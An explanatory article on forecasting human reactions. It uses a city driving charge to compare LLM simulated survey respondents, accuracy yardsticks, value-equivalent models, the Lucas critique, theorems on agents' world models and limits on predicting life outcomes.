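# How much of the world must a model simulate to predict human reactions accurately?

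## What is being predicted, and what counts as accurate

A government considering a tax or a company considering a price rise wants to know how people will react before it commits. Opinion polls, pilot schemes, experiments and statistical models can all help predict this. In the 2020s researchers added large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They prompt a model to answer questions as a described person would, and treat the answers as a forecast of what real people would say. AI systems that plan on someone's behalf need the same kind of forecast, because a plan that involves people can fail if they do something unexpected.

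Every forecast of human reactions leaves out most of the world, and how much it can safely leave out depends on what the forecast is for. For example, a traffic model omits the opinions that a poll is designed to measure.

Take a city that wants to charge people for driving into the centre. Its officials could want to predict at least five things:

- Average support. If every resident answered the question "How far do you support the charge?" on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), what would the mean be?
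- The spread of opinion, meaning how much the answers differ between people. A mean of 4 can come from a city where nobody cares much. It can also come from a city of 1s and 7s, where the council should expect protests.
- One resident's answer. The city may want to know who in particular will object, and why.
- The change in driving. How many fewer car trips will people make with the charge than without it? Statisticians call the average difference that an intervention makes its treatment effect.
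- Approval of the plan. Suppose an AI system drafts the scheme and the council's transport committee scores each draft out of ten. The committee is then the overseer, and the system's estimate of its score is the predicted approval. The committee may like a plan that residents hate, or one that leaves traffic as it was.

Success with one of these is weak evidence of success with another. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a study of simulated answers to a European survey, recommends that researchers validate the quantity they intend to estimate.

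Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) studied a closely similar case in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*. They had language models represent communities in Chicago and Houston and vote on 27 transit plans. Each plan combined a bus fare, a sales tax and a per-trip fee for drivers, each set at a low, medium or high level. They also ran a conventional travel model, in which residents choose between car and bus based on cost and access, more cars slow everyone down, and slower roads change their choices again. The simulated vote concerns whether people approve of a plan, while the travel model concerns how much they drive.

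### Predicting an outcome and simulating a process

A world model is whatever a system uses to predict what will follow from a situation or an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its core as a rule that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. For the city, the current state includes today's traffic, incomes and bus service, the action is the charge, and the next state is the traffic some months later.

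This definition leaves open how the prediction comes about. The officials could collect figures from cities that already have a charge and fit a regression:

fall in traffic = a + b × (size of charge) + c × (bus frequency)

They would put in their own city's charge and bus frequency and read off the result. The whole model consists of three numbers, with no streets or drivers. Or they could simulate the city street by street. Each household would have a home, a workplace and perhaps a car. Every morning it would choose how to travel, the cars would queue at the junctions, and drivers stuck in a queue would try another route the next day. The forecast would come from counting the cars.

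Some researchers reserve the term "world model" for models that, like the street simulation, represent how an outcome comes about. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) gives the example of a regression that uses income, number of children and similar facts to forecast whether a client will default on a loan. The paper does not count it as a "mechanistic" world model because it does not represent how the default comes about. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds both usages in the literature, one centred on understanding the process and the other on predicting what happens, and puts understanding first for the physical world. Under the broad definition given above, the regression and the street simulation are both world models and differ only in detail.

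The street simulation's detail lets the officials predict what happens if they exempt taxis or close a bridge, which they cannot do with the regression. But somebody has to estimate every rule in the simulation, and an error on the first simulated morning carries over into the second. Chu and colleagues therefore set extra conditions for a simulator that chains many steps together. Its forecasts must stay usable over the whole chain, shift in a sensible direction when the action changes, and respect the rules of the domain. The regression's weakness is that its accuracy depends on how closely this city resembles the cities that supplied the data.

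### Making a language model answer as a person

A language model that answers survey questions as a resident is more like the regression, because it produces an answer without simulating the resident's day step by step.

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the method, describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the paper's example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come" but less likely after "Can you eat". Adding a description of a person to the text likewise raises the probability of the answers that go with people of that description in the model's training text.

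The description, called the persona, often gives only age, sex, education and politics. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs as a short first-person self-portrait that stopped where the answer should come, and the model completed the text. With today's chat models, researchers usually write instructions instead. In a dietary example in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić tells the model that it is taking part in a survey, gives it a demographic profile, and asks it to list the last day's food and drink. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the country and the year, builds the profile from the person's answers to other survey questions, and requires a brief explanation along with the chosen option. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) also include a few of the respondent's earlier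 answers, and they shuffle answer options that have no natural order, since a model may be biased towards a particular label.

For the driving charge, a researcher could tell the model it is taking part in a city survey as a 34-year-old woman with a degree who votes for the left, describe the charge, and ask for a single number from 1 to 7. A model prompted this way is a simulated respondent. A few hundred simulated respondents, with personas that match the city's population, make up a simulated sample, or "silicon sample".

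*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways to get a numerical answer from a model. The simplest is repeated sampling. The model picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a 5 on one run and a 3 on the next. The standard procedure assumes that each run is one draw from the range of answers that a person like the one described in the prompt might give, as *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) explains.

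One can also skip the draws and read the probabilities directly. For the woman of 34, the model might assign probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 15% and 5% to the answers "1" to "7", which gives an expected answer of 4.25. When the software does not list these probabilities, one can supply each possible reply and calculate how probable the model makes that wording, as *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) did for one family of models. A third approach is to ask the model to write out the percentages. The prompt in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) does this and includes a warning against assuming that a person always responds the same way. The three approaches may give different results, even for the same model and persona.

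To get from personas to a city, one averages over them, as *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) does with answer probabilities:

P(answer) = sum over personas of P(persona) × P(answer | persona)

The model supplies only the last term. The share of each persona has to come from a census or a real survey, because the people who wrote the model's training text are not a representative sample of any city's population. Argyle and colleagues devised their method partly to correct for this.

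### Five residents and their simulated counterparts

The table below is invented. It shows five residents' real answers about the charge and the answers of simulated respondents whose personas gave only age, sex, education and politics. It also lists weekly car trips into the centre without and with the charge.

| Resident | Support, real | Support, simulated | Trips, real | Trips, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
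| Nadia, 34, a nurse on night shifts | 1 | 5 | 5 → 5 | 3 → 2 |
| Colin, 52, a plumber | 2 | 3 | 5 → 4 | 4 → 2 |
| Ruth, 45, a shopkeeper in the centre | 4 | 4 | 3 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| Tomasz, 67, retired, with asthma | 6 | 3 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 |
| Joan, 29, who cycles everywhere | 7 | 5 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Average | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 → 2.4 | 3.0 → 1.8 |

The error in the mean is the simulated average minus the human average, here 4.0 − 4.0 = 0. To compare questions with different scales, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) divides the absolute value of this error by the standard deviation of the human answers.

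The standard deviation is also the measure of spread. The real answers lie 3, 2, 0, 2 and 3 points from their mean. The squares of these distances average 5.2, so the standard deviation is 2.28, the square root of 5.2. The same calculation gives 0.89 for the simulated answers. The ratio of standard deviations is 0.89 / 2.28 = 0.39. A ratio of 1 would mean the simulated residents differ as much as the real ones do. A ratio of 0.39 means they are far too alike.

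Peng and colleagues measure individual accuracy by taking the average distance between each person's answer and the simulated one, dividing it by the length of the scale, and subtracting the result from 1. The five simulated answers miss by 4, 1, 0, 3 and 2 points, or 2 on average. The scale from 1 to 7 is 6 points long, so accuracy is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. Other studies count exact matches, especially when the options have no order. The simulation gets one resident in five right by that count.

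Correlation across people measures whether residents who support the charge more than others have simulated counterparts who also do. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is exactly 0. Joan's real and simulated answers are both high. Nadia's simulated answer is also high because her persona doesn't mention that she works when no buses run, but her real answer is very low.

Accuracy and correlation can diverge, as a small example from Peng and colleagues shows. If two people answer 2 and 4, a simulation that returns 3 for both is one point off each time. One that returns 3 and 5 is equally far off but puts the two people in the right order. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) adds that accuracy does not reflect order when all the simulated answers are close to the human mean. It also matters which correlation a study reports. A correlation across one person's answers to many questions can be high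 even if the simulation cannot distinguish between people at all, because almost everyone rates clean air above parking fines.

The charge cuts real driving from 3.0 to 2.4 trips a week, a treatment effect of −0.6, while the simulated effect is −1.2. The simulation gets the direction right but doubles the size, so a city that relied on it would plan for 40% less traffic and get 20% less. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) scores the direction of a simulated effect first and then, if the direction is right, the size. The table can list Nadia's week both with and without the charge because it is invented, but real studies have to compare groups of people, ideally formed at random.

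Approval needs no formula of its own. If the system predicts a score of 8 and the committee gives 5, the error is 3.

These measures all check one question at a time, so a simulated sample can pass on every question and still contain combinations of answers that no real person holds. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore compare whole completed questionnaires. They find the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one, take the distance that 95% of respondents fall below, and divide it by the same figure calculated among the real respondents alone. A result near 1 means the simulated sample covers the real respondents about as well as another real sample would.

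### A trivial guess and a second interview

Predicting a 4 for every resident would also give an accuracy of 0.67, since the misses of 3, 2, 0, 2 and 3 points again average 2. Even random numbers between 1 and 7 would score about 0.59. For these five people, the simulation therefore gave the city no better predictions than the average would have.

Researchers use different trivial guesses for this comparison. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses random answers, the most common answer and the sample mean. Ahnert and colleagues shuffle the real answers among the respondents, which keeps the overall distribution but removes all information about who gave which answer.

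The other yardstick is test–retest agreement, which measures how closely people's answers match when they are asked the same questions twice. Suppose the city interviews the five residents again two weeks later and they answer 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6. Two of them have moved by a point, so their second answers predict their first with an accuracy of 0.93. Park and colleagues measured this agreement by asking their participants the same questions again after about two weeks. Answers change because some people are unsure what they think, some change their minds, and the questions measure opinion imprecisely. It would be unreasonable to expect a simulation to reach 1.0 when the residents themselves reach 0.93.

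Some studies report accuracy as a share of test–retest agreement. For the five residents that share is 0.67 / 0.93, or about 71%, a respectable-looking figure for a method that does no better than writing 4 in every box. It is more informative to place the simulation between the two yardsticks:

(accuracy − trivial guess) / (test–retest agreement − trivial guess)

For the table this comes to 0. A simulation that matched the residents as well as they match themselves would score 1.

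A forecast can exceed test–retest agreement, because the second interview contains chance variation that a good forecast can avoid. If each answer is a stable opinion plus independent noise, and the two interviews correlate at 0.81, then predictions from a forecaster who knew every stable opinion exactly would correlate with the first interview at √0.81, or 0.90. Irreducible error is a separate quantity, defined as the error that remains for the best possible predictor given stated information.

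Predictions of averages and treatment effects are judged against different benchmarks. The trivial guess might be that the charge has no effect, or the same effect as in a neighboring city. A second sample of real people, or a second run of the experiment, replaces the second interview.

### What a model could include

The simulated answers in the table were wrong because the personas were incomplete. The things a model might include fall into four layers.

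Most simulated surveys work on the person layer. A persona covers a little of it. A digital twin, a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview, covers more and might include Tomasz's asthma.

The situation, as distinct from the person, includes the bus timetable, the price of parking and the wording of the survey question. *GATSim* (2025) simulates city travellers with language models. For each traveller, the model receives a role profile describing the person, the current traffic as part of the situation, and memories retrieved from earlier in the simulation. It then returns a reflection and a plan for the next step.

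Colin's reaction also depends on other people. He may turn against the charge after a week of complaints from customers. If enough of his neighbours stop driving, the roads clear and driving becomes attractive again. Forecasters often simulate these effects with an agent-based model, in which many agents follow rules and affect one another.

The last layer is the influence of the forecast itself. Chu and colleagues call the social world reflexive, because people's beliefs about its state change that state. If the city announces that most residents will oppose the charge, opponents may be encouraged to organise, or supporters may start to campaign. An official who keeps the forecast private can leave this layer out of the model, but one who publishes it a week before the vote changes the reaction being forecast.

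## When a partial model is enough

Nobody can simulate a whole city down to each resident's state of mind, and officials who have to set a charge may not need to. The argument for a smaller model has three steps:

1. The city wants the model in order to choose among options.
2. A detail matters to the choice only if leaving it out would change which option looks best.
3. The city can therefore leave out every other detail.

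Suppose the options are €5 and €10 a day, and the council prefers €5 as long as it cuts car trips by at least 20%. The officials need only a rough estimate of how the price affects car trips, because forecasts of 24% and 35% lead to the same choice. They can ignore the drivers' jobs and opinions, which they would need to know to predict protests.

Then a councillor proposes to exempt people who live in the centre. Assume the €5 charge cuts the trips of everyone who pays it by 24%. If central residents make 10% of all car trips, total trips fall by 21.6% with the exemption, and €5 is still enough. If they make 40%, total trips fall by only 14.4%, and €5 is too low. The model now has to include where drivers live, which made no difference when everyone paid the same.

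*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can be partial. It can cover only some actions or predict only some features of the outcome. The officials' first model does both, because it covers only two prices and predicts only trips.

### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the argument. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. A policy here is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "charge €5 whenever traffic is heavy". Its value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less.

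Planners often calculate these numbers by repeating a step called the Bellman update:

T_π v(s) = average of [r(s, a) + γ × v(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action that policy π picks, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. The function v is the current estimate of each state's value, and γ is a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1. The update sets the value of the city's current state to this year's reward plus the discounted value of next year's state, averaged over all the actions the policy might pick and all the states that might follow. Repeated updates converge to the policy's true value function from any starting estimate.

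The model's job is to supply the rewards and the probabilities of the next states. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if both produce the same updates:

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

T is the update under one model and T̃ the update under the other. Usually one of the two is the real environment.

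For example, suppose next year's roads will be clear, busy or jammed, and the council values these states at 10, 6 and 2. In reality the charge leads to clear or jammed roads with equal probability, so the average value is 6. A model that predicts busy roads with certainty also gives 6. With an immediate reward of 1 and a γ of 0.9, both updates come to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The model's forecast is always wrong, but it gives the correct result for a council that cares only about these values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this approach as keeping a model correct on value even where it is wrong about the full range of observations.

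If we add the ambulance service, which cares only about jams and values the three states at 0, 0 and −10, the model is no longer adequate, because the true average is −5 and the model's is 0. Adding a function can only rule out models, because a model must satisfy the new equation as well as all the old ones. Here only the true probabilities satisfy both functions' equations, since three probabilities that sum to 1 contain only two free numbers.

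A larger set of policies has the same effect. A model with the right price response and the wrong map of where drivers live passes as long as Π contains only uniform charges, and fails once it contains the exemption. Grimm and colleagues calculated how fast the room for error shrinks. With |S| states, |A| actions, m policies and k functions, none of them a combination of the others, the set of adequate transition models has at most this many dimensions:

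|S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

The product m × k appears because each new function tests the model under every policy. When m reaches the number of actions and k reaches the number of states, the bound is zero and only the true model remains.

Value equivalence also gives a reason, besides efficiency, to design a model for its intended use. A small model cannot be right about everything. Grimm and colleagues proved that fitting such a model as closely as possible to the observed transitions can produce one that is not value equivalent, even when an equally small value-equivalent model exists.

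### Options missing from the list

The principle is of little help to a planner with many options if every extra requirement pushes the model towards a perfect copy of the world. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) therefore dropped the requirement that updates match for arbitrary functions, and required only that the model give each policy its true value function. Even when this requirement covers every possible policy, many different models can meet it, and planning with any of them yields a policy that is optimal in the real environment. Features that never affect value, such as the colour of the cars, can behave in any way inside the model.

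However, the guarantee holds only if the model gives the right value for every policy that picks a definite action in each state. If the model isn't required to value the only optimal policy correctly, it may rank that policy below a worse one. So the officials can safely drop details only after they have listed the options, and their list may miss the best scheme because nobody has proposed it yet.

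Khetarpal and colleagues quantified this trade-off. Suppose only one sequence of five measures solves the city's traffic problem. Random search among 20 possible measures would need 20⁵ attempts on average, or 3.2 million. With a shortlist of four, it would need 4⁵, or 1,024. But if the shortlist lacks any measure in the sequence, the search never succeeds. They therefore propose trying unlisted actions with a small probability. They proved that an adaptive version of this method is worse than choosing the best probability for each task by only a modest factor, proportional to the length of the plan.

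They also tested shortlists on a simulated robot arm that moves blocks, with a language model predicting the result of each move. With three blocks and a limit of four simulated searches, the language model found no rewarding plans when it considered all moves, but found some when it considered only feasible moves. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, errors in the shortlist still ruined the search.

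Training a model to predict value does not guarantee value equivalence either. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and its own moves but not the next screen or board. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 such agents on three simple games and compared the models' predicted rewards with the real ones. The predictions were close to perfect one or two steps ahead but got worse with each further step, over horizons of at most ten steps. They were also worse for sequences of moves that the agent seldom made. In two of the games, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agent learned later. When He and colleagues did not steer the planner's search towards familiar moves, the planner failed completely in two games. A city that fits its model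 to small changes in parking fees could have the same problem when it uses the model to compare large charges.

### The Lucas critique

Even a complete list of options and relevant features leaves a further problem, which is that people may respond differently to the same features under a new policy. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, raised this objection in 1976 against the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. These models had the form

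next state = F(current state, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for numbers fitted to past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, economists put it into the equation and kept θ as it was. But θ summarises people's decisions. People base their decisions partly on what they expect, and a new policy gives them reason to expect something else. When the policy changes, θ changes too.

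Economists had estimated the effect of tax credits on new equipment as if firms believed each credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to disappear next year has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year. He calculated that a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. For a frequent credit that is always brief, the ratio was about 7.

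In his most famous case, a model of inflation, output exceeds its trend only when prices rise faster than people expected. As long as people expect 2% inflation, output will be higher in years when inflation is higher. If a government treats this as a lasting trade-off and raises inflation to 4% permanently, people will come to expect 4% and output will return to its trend.

The city would make this mistake if it estimated its price response from a one-week trial. Colin, the plumber, can put off his jobs in the centre until the trial ends, so his trips might fall to zero. Under a permanent charge he has nothing to wait for and will mostly pay. A family might sell its second car because of a permanent charge, but not because of a single week. The trial could therefore overstate or understate the permanent effect, and a larger sample of drivers in the same week would not show which.

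A model that forecasts well may still fail to predict how people will react to new rules. Lucas accepted that the economic models forecast well over the short term, and thought this was partly because forecasters kept adjusting them as θ drifted. Such adjustments help to predict next month's traffic under today's rules, but they do not show how θ will change under rules that drivers have never faced.

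### Modelling what stays fixed

The usual reply is to model the causes that a policy does not change and derive people's decisions from them. For the charge, these might include how much drivers value an hour of their time, what they can afford and which other routes they have. With an assumption about what drivers expect, the model can use the same few quantities to make separate predictions for a trial week, a permanent charge and an exemption.

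Economists have worked on such models since the 1970s, and some now use AI agents for this. *Economic World Model* (2026) simulates an economy as the joint result of its agents' decisions. The simulated distribution of household consumption overlapped with the observed one by 94.9%. When language-model agents tested tax policies in the simulation before choosing one, GDP was about 9% to 10% higher than when they chose policies directly. This GDP is itself simulated, so the gain does not show that real households would respond to the new taxes as the simulated ones did. The match with observed consumption doesn't show this either, for the reason Lucas gave.

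The newer a policy is, the more structure a forecast of it needs. In his lecture notes on *Econometric Causality* (2023), Heckman distinguishes applying a known intervention in a new place from forecasting the effects of one that has never been tried. He thinks the untried intervention requires a structural model with new ingredients. Other cities already charge drivers, for example, so officials can start from the effects measured there and adjust for local differences. A charge that rose with each driver's income might have no precedent to start from.

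The reply also has a weakness, because somebody has to decide which quantities stay fixed. How much Ruth values driving to her shop may change once half the street cycles.

For modest policy changes over short periods, people may have little reason to revise their expectations, and relations fitted to past data can be enough. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, show the limits of this approach. They calculated the best path for US interest rates in 2006 and 2007, assuming each move would surprise the public. The path required large surprises quarter after quarter, which the public would probably have come to anticipate. They also studied announced paths, using a method based on how the economy had responded to several distinct kinds of policy news. Earlier work had shown that this method withstands the Lucas critique in a large class of linear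 models. The researcher needs to identify only the combined effects of the policy news, not every force that moves the economy, so a partial model can still allow for changing expectations.

### What broad competence requires

The results so far concern how small a model can be for a given decision. A group at Google DeepMind instead asked what model one can reconstruct from the choices of an agent that decides well in many circumstances.

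In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that must make good decisions after its environment changes. Their example is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and then moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the new patients. Richens and Everitt measure performance by regret, which is how far the expected result falls short of the best achievable one. They prove that if regret stays low under all changes of a broad class, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the result. The model becomes more accurate as regret falls and is exact at zero regret. The class covers every change that alters a single variable without depending on the others, and random mixtures of such changes.

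The proof works by questioning the agent. One could ask the doctor to classify a patient who had received the treatment with probability q, and raise q until the answer switches from high risk to low. The value of q at which the answer switches gives an equation for the probabilities behind the answer, and one can recover them all by asking enough such questions.

Under this result, the model can still leave out anything that doesn't affect the outcome. But the result rests on two strong assumptions, that the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable and that its decision doesn't affect the environment. Sorting patients meets the second condition, but a driving charge does not, because it is meant to change traffic. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such decisions but did not prove that it does.

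Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to change the environment. They vary the goals and keep the environment the same. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and the agent may also face a choice between alternative sequences. If a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its choice reveals which it is more likely to manage. Suppose that for all goals up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Then its choices determine each transition probability P of the environment with an error of at most

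√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 at a depth of 51 and 0.05 at a depth of 201, so longer plans require a more accurate model. The model can still be inaccurate about rare events. For an event with a probability of 1%, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, so the agent's estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 3%. An agent could plan well for most goals in a city without a good estimate of the risk of a riot.

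Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can choose optimally for every goal that its very next action must achieve, yet its choices can reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

An agent needs to know less to pursue new goals than to cope with a changed environment. Districts with good bus services tend to have fewer cars, perhaps because the buses let people give up their cars or because people without cars move there. An agent pursuing various goals in the city as it stands doesn't need to know which explanation is true, but it does once something outside its control changes the bus network. Competence can also be limited to certain actions. Khetarpal and colleagues proved that an agent that plans well with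 a given set of actions must have a model of those actions, which need not cover any others.

A system that only recommends one of two prices therefore needs a very limited model, while one that must pursue any goal over many steps needs an accurate model of how the city changes. The 2025 theorem shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and that the transition probabilities never change. According to the Lucas critique, these probabilities do change when people revise their expectations. Including residents' expectations in the state could restore the assumption of fixed probabilities, but the agent would then no longer see the complete state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with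 an incomplete view. In the city, such an agent would have to infer drivers' expectations from what they do and say.

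## What no amount of detail can predict

If two residents look identical in the city's records, and one supports the charge while the other opposes it, any forecast based on those records will be wrong about at least one of them. A better algorithm cannot fix this without a fact that distinguishes the two, and sometimes no such fact exists yet when the city makes its forecast.

### Irreducible error and learning error

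Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split prediction error into two parts. Let X be the information about a person, Y the outcome and f(X) the forecast. When one measures error by squared distance, the best forecast for people with the same X is their average outcome, E(Y | X). For any other forecast,

average of (Y − f(X))² = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (f(X) − E(Y | X))²

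Var(Y | X) is the variance of the outcome among people with the same X, and its average is the irreducible error. The last term is the learning error, which comes from getting the group averages wrong. A better algorithm or a larger sample can reduce only the learning error.

Suppose the city consists of the five residents who answered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. If the officials know nothing about them individually, the best forecast is 4 for everyone, and the irreducible error is the full variance of 5.2. Then they learn who drives into the centre at least three times a week. Nadia, Colin and Ruth do, and their answers average 2.33. Tomasz and Joan do not, and theirs average 6.5. Using each group's average as its forecast reduces the error to 1.03.

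The same thing happens with any extra fact Z:

average of Var(Y | X) = average of Var(Y | X, Z) + average of Var(E(Y | X, Z) | X)

The last term is the variation that Z accounts for. It cannot be negative, so more information either lowers the irreducible error or leaves it unchanged. Whether an error is irreducible or a reaction is unpredictable therefore depends on what information is available.

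Most of the studies below report R², which is 1 minus the ratio of squared error to total variance. It is 0 for a forecast that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect forecast. For the five residents, the highest R² possible from driving habits alone is 1 − 1.03/5.2, or 0.80.

That limit is easy to reach with two groups but very hard with many. Lundberg and colleagues used data with 12,942 facts about each family. Even if every fact were a yes or a no, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost every family is then alone in its group, and the forecaster has to guess which other families resemble it. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), adding more people to the data reduces only the learning error. Adding more facts about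 each person reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, so extra detail can make a forecast worse.

### An exact copy on a different morning

If the officials also knew each resident's name, the irreducible error for the five would be zero, but only because each of them has answered just once. When Colin was asked again two weeks later, he changed his answer from 2 to 3.

No persona or interview could describe Colin as completely as an exact copy of him, made on Monday night with every memory and brain cell in place. But if an interviewer asks Colin about the charge on Tuesday morning and the copy on Wednesday morning, they may give different answers. Colin might drive straight to his first job on Tuesday, while the copy sits in a jam for forty minutes on Wednesday and begins to think that clear roads might be worth €5.

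To be sure of the same answer, one would also have to copy the traffic jam, including the roadworks, the weather and what the other drivers did that morning. One would have to copy the wording of the question, the questions before it, the interviewer's tone and whatever a customer said to Colin at eight o'clock. The longer the gap between copying Colin and asking the question, the more of the city has time to affect him. If random events inside the brain can change an answer, even copying all of this would not guarantee the same one.

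The best forecast for an unknown morning is Colin's average over mornings. If he answers 2 on half of them and 3 on the other half, the forecast is 2.5, with an irreducible squared error of 0.25. The variance between residents is 5.2, so for a question like this one, the answer depends much more on who is asked than on which morning they are asked.

Over longer periods, events can matter much more. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study. Researchers had tried to predict the children's school grades at age 15, on a scale from 1 to 4, using data that ended at age 9. The interviewers chose many of the children because the best algorithm's predictions for them had been far off.

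Some of the errors came from coarse measurement. A girl called Hennessey described how she felt about her mother as "not very close", the lowest option available. That answer did not show that the two fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 2.71, and she got 1.25. In other cases, nobody had asked about something important. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each day while her mother was in trouble. Some events happened too late for any questionnaire to record. Bella's father died after the last interview that the algorithm could use. Charles, who went to school online, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother ended the arrangement.

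A perfect copy of Hennessey at nine would include what the questionnaire missed. Predicting Lola's outcome would require a copy of the neighbour too. A copy of Charles at nine would not help predict where he would sit during lessons six years later. These explanations come from interviews held after the outcomes, and people can find a reason for almost anything. They show where errors can come from, but not how much each source contributes.

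### How well researchers can predict lives

The algorithm that failed on these children was the best entry in the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. In the challenge, 160 teams received the same data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables collected between a child's birth and age 9. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half. The outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted or had gone short of necessities, and whether the main carer had been laid off or had taken part in job training.

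The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives exact figures of 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A regression with four variables chosen by an expert did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the other entries. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was 9.

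The teams used many different methods, but any two sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. This suggests that the teams had found most of what their methods could detect in the data, although they might all have missed the same pattern.

Later work on the same families has not raised the scores. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Where the two studies overlapped, the scores were similar to those of the Challenge's winners, and the median gain over a regression on a single variable was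 0.01.

A few outcomes were far more predictable. R² reached 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. For height, a regression on sex and height at age nine did about as well as the full procedure. An outcome that changes slowly, or that follows closely from an earlier measurement, can be predicted with little other information. Likewise, the city may be able to predict next month's car trips better from last month's than from a long interview.

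Cantrell and colleagues used established machine-learning methods, and we don't yet know how well newer ones would predict these outcomes. Some researchers now pretrain models on many tables of data. *LifeSentence* (2026) instead writes out life events in ordinary language and trains an existing language model on the text.

### Can anyone know where the limit lies?

Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that a low score could mean either that luck plays a major role in people's lives or that social scientists' theories lack important variables. She thought it was too early to tell which.

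Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can ever tell how much error is irreducible. They distinguish error that comes from a lack of knowledge from error that comes from inherent randomness. To measure the random error, one would first have to eliminate the other kind by measuring every relevant fact perfectly and finding the true relation between the facts and the outcome. Nobody could know that they had done this. Error that counts as irreducible today may disappear when someone collects a new kind of data. Essays are one example. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, language models used them to predict the abilities and education of people born in Britain in 1958.

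By their argument, no one can claim to have found the final limit, but a planner rarely needs to know it. The city has to decide with the information it can get before the charge starts. Researchers can estimate how much error remains with that information, and how much a known source of chance would cause by itself.

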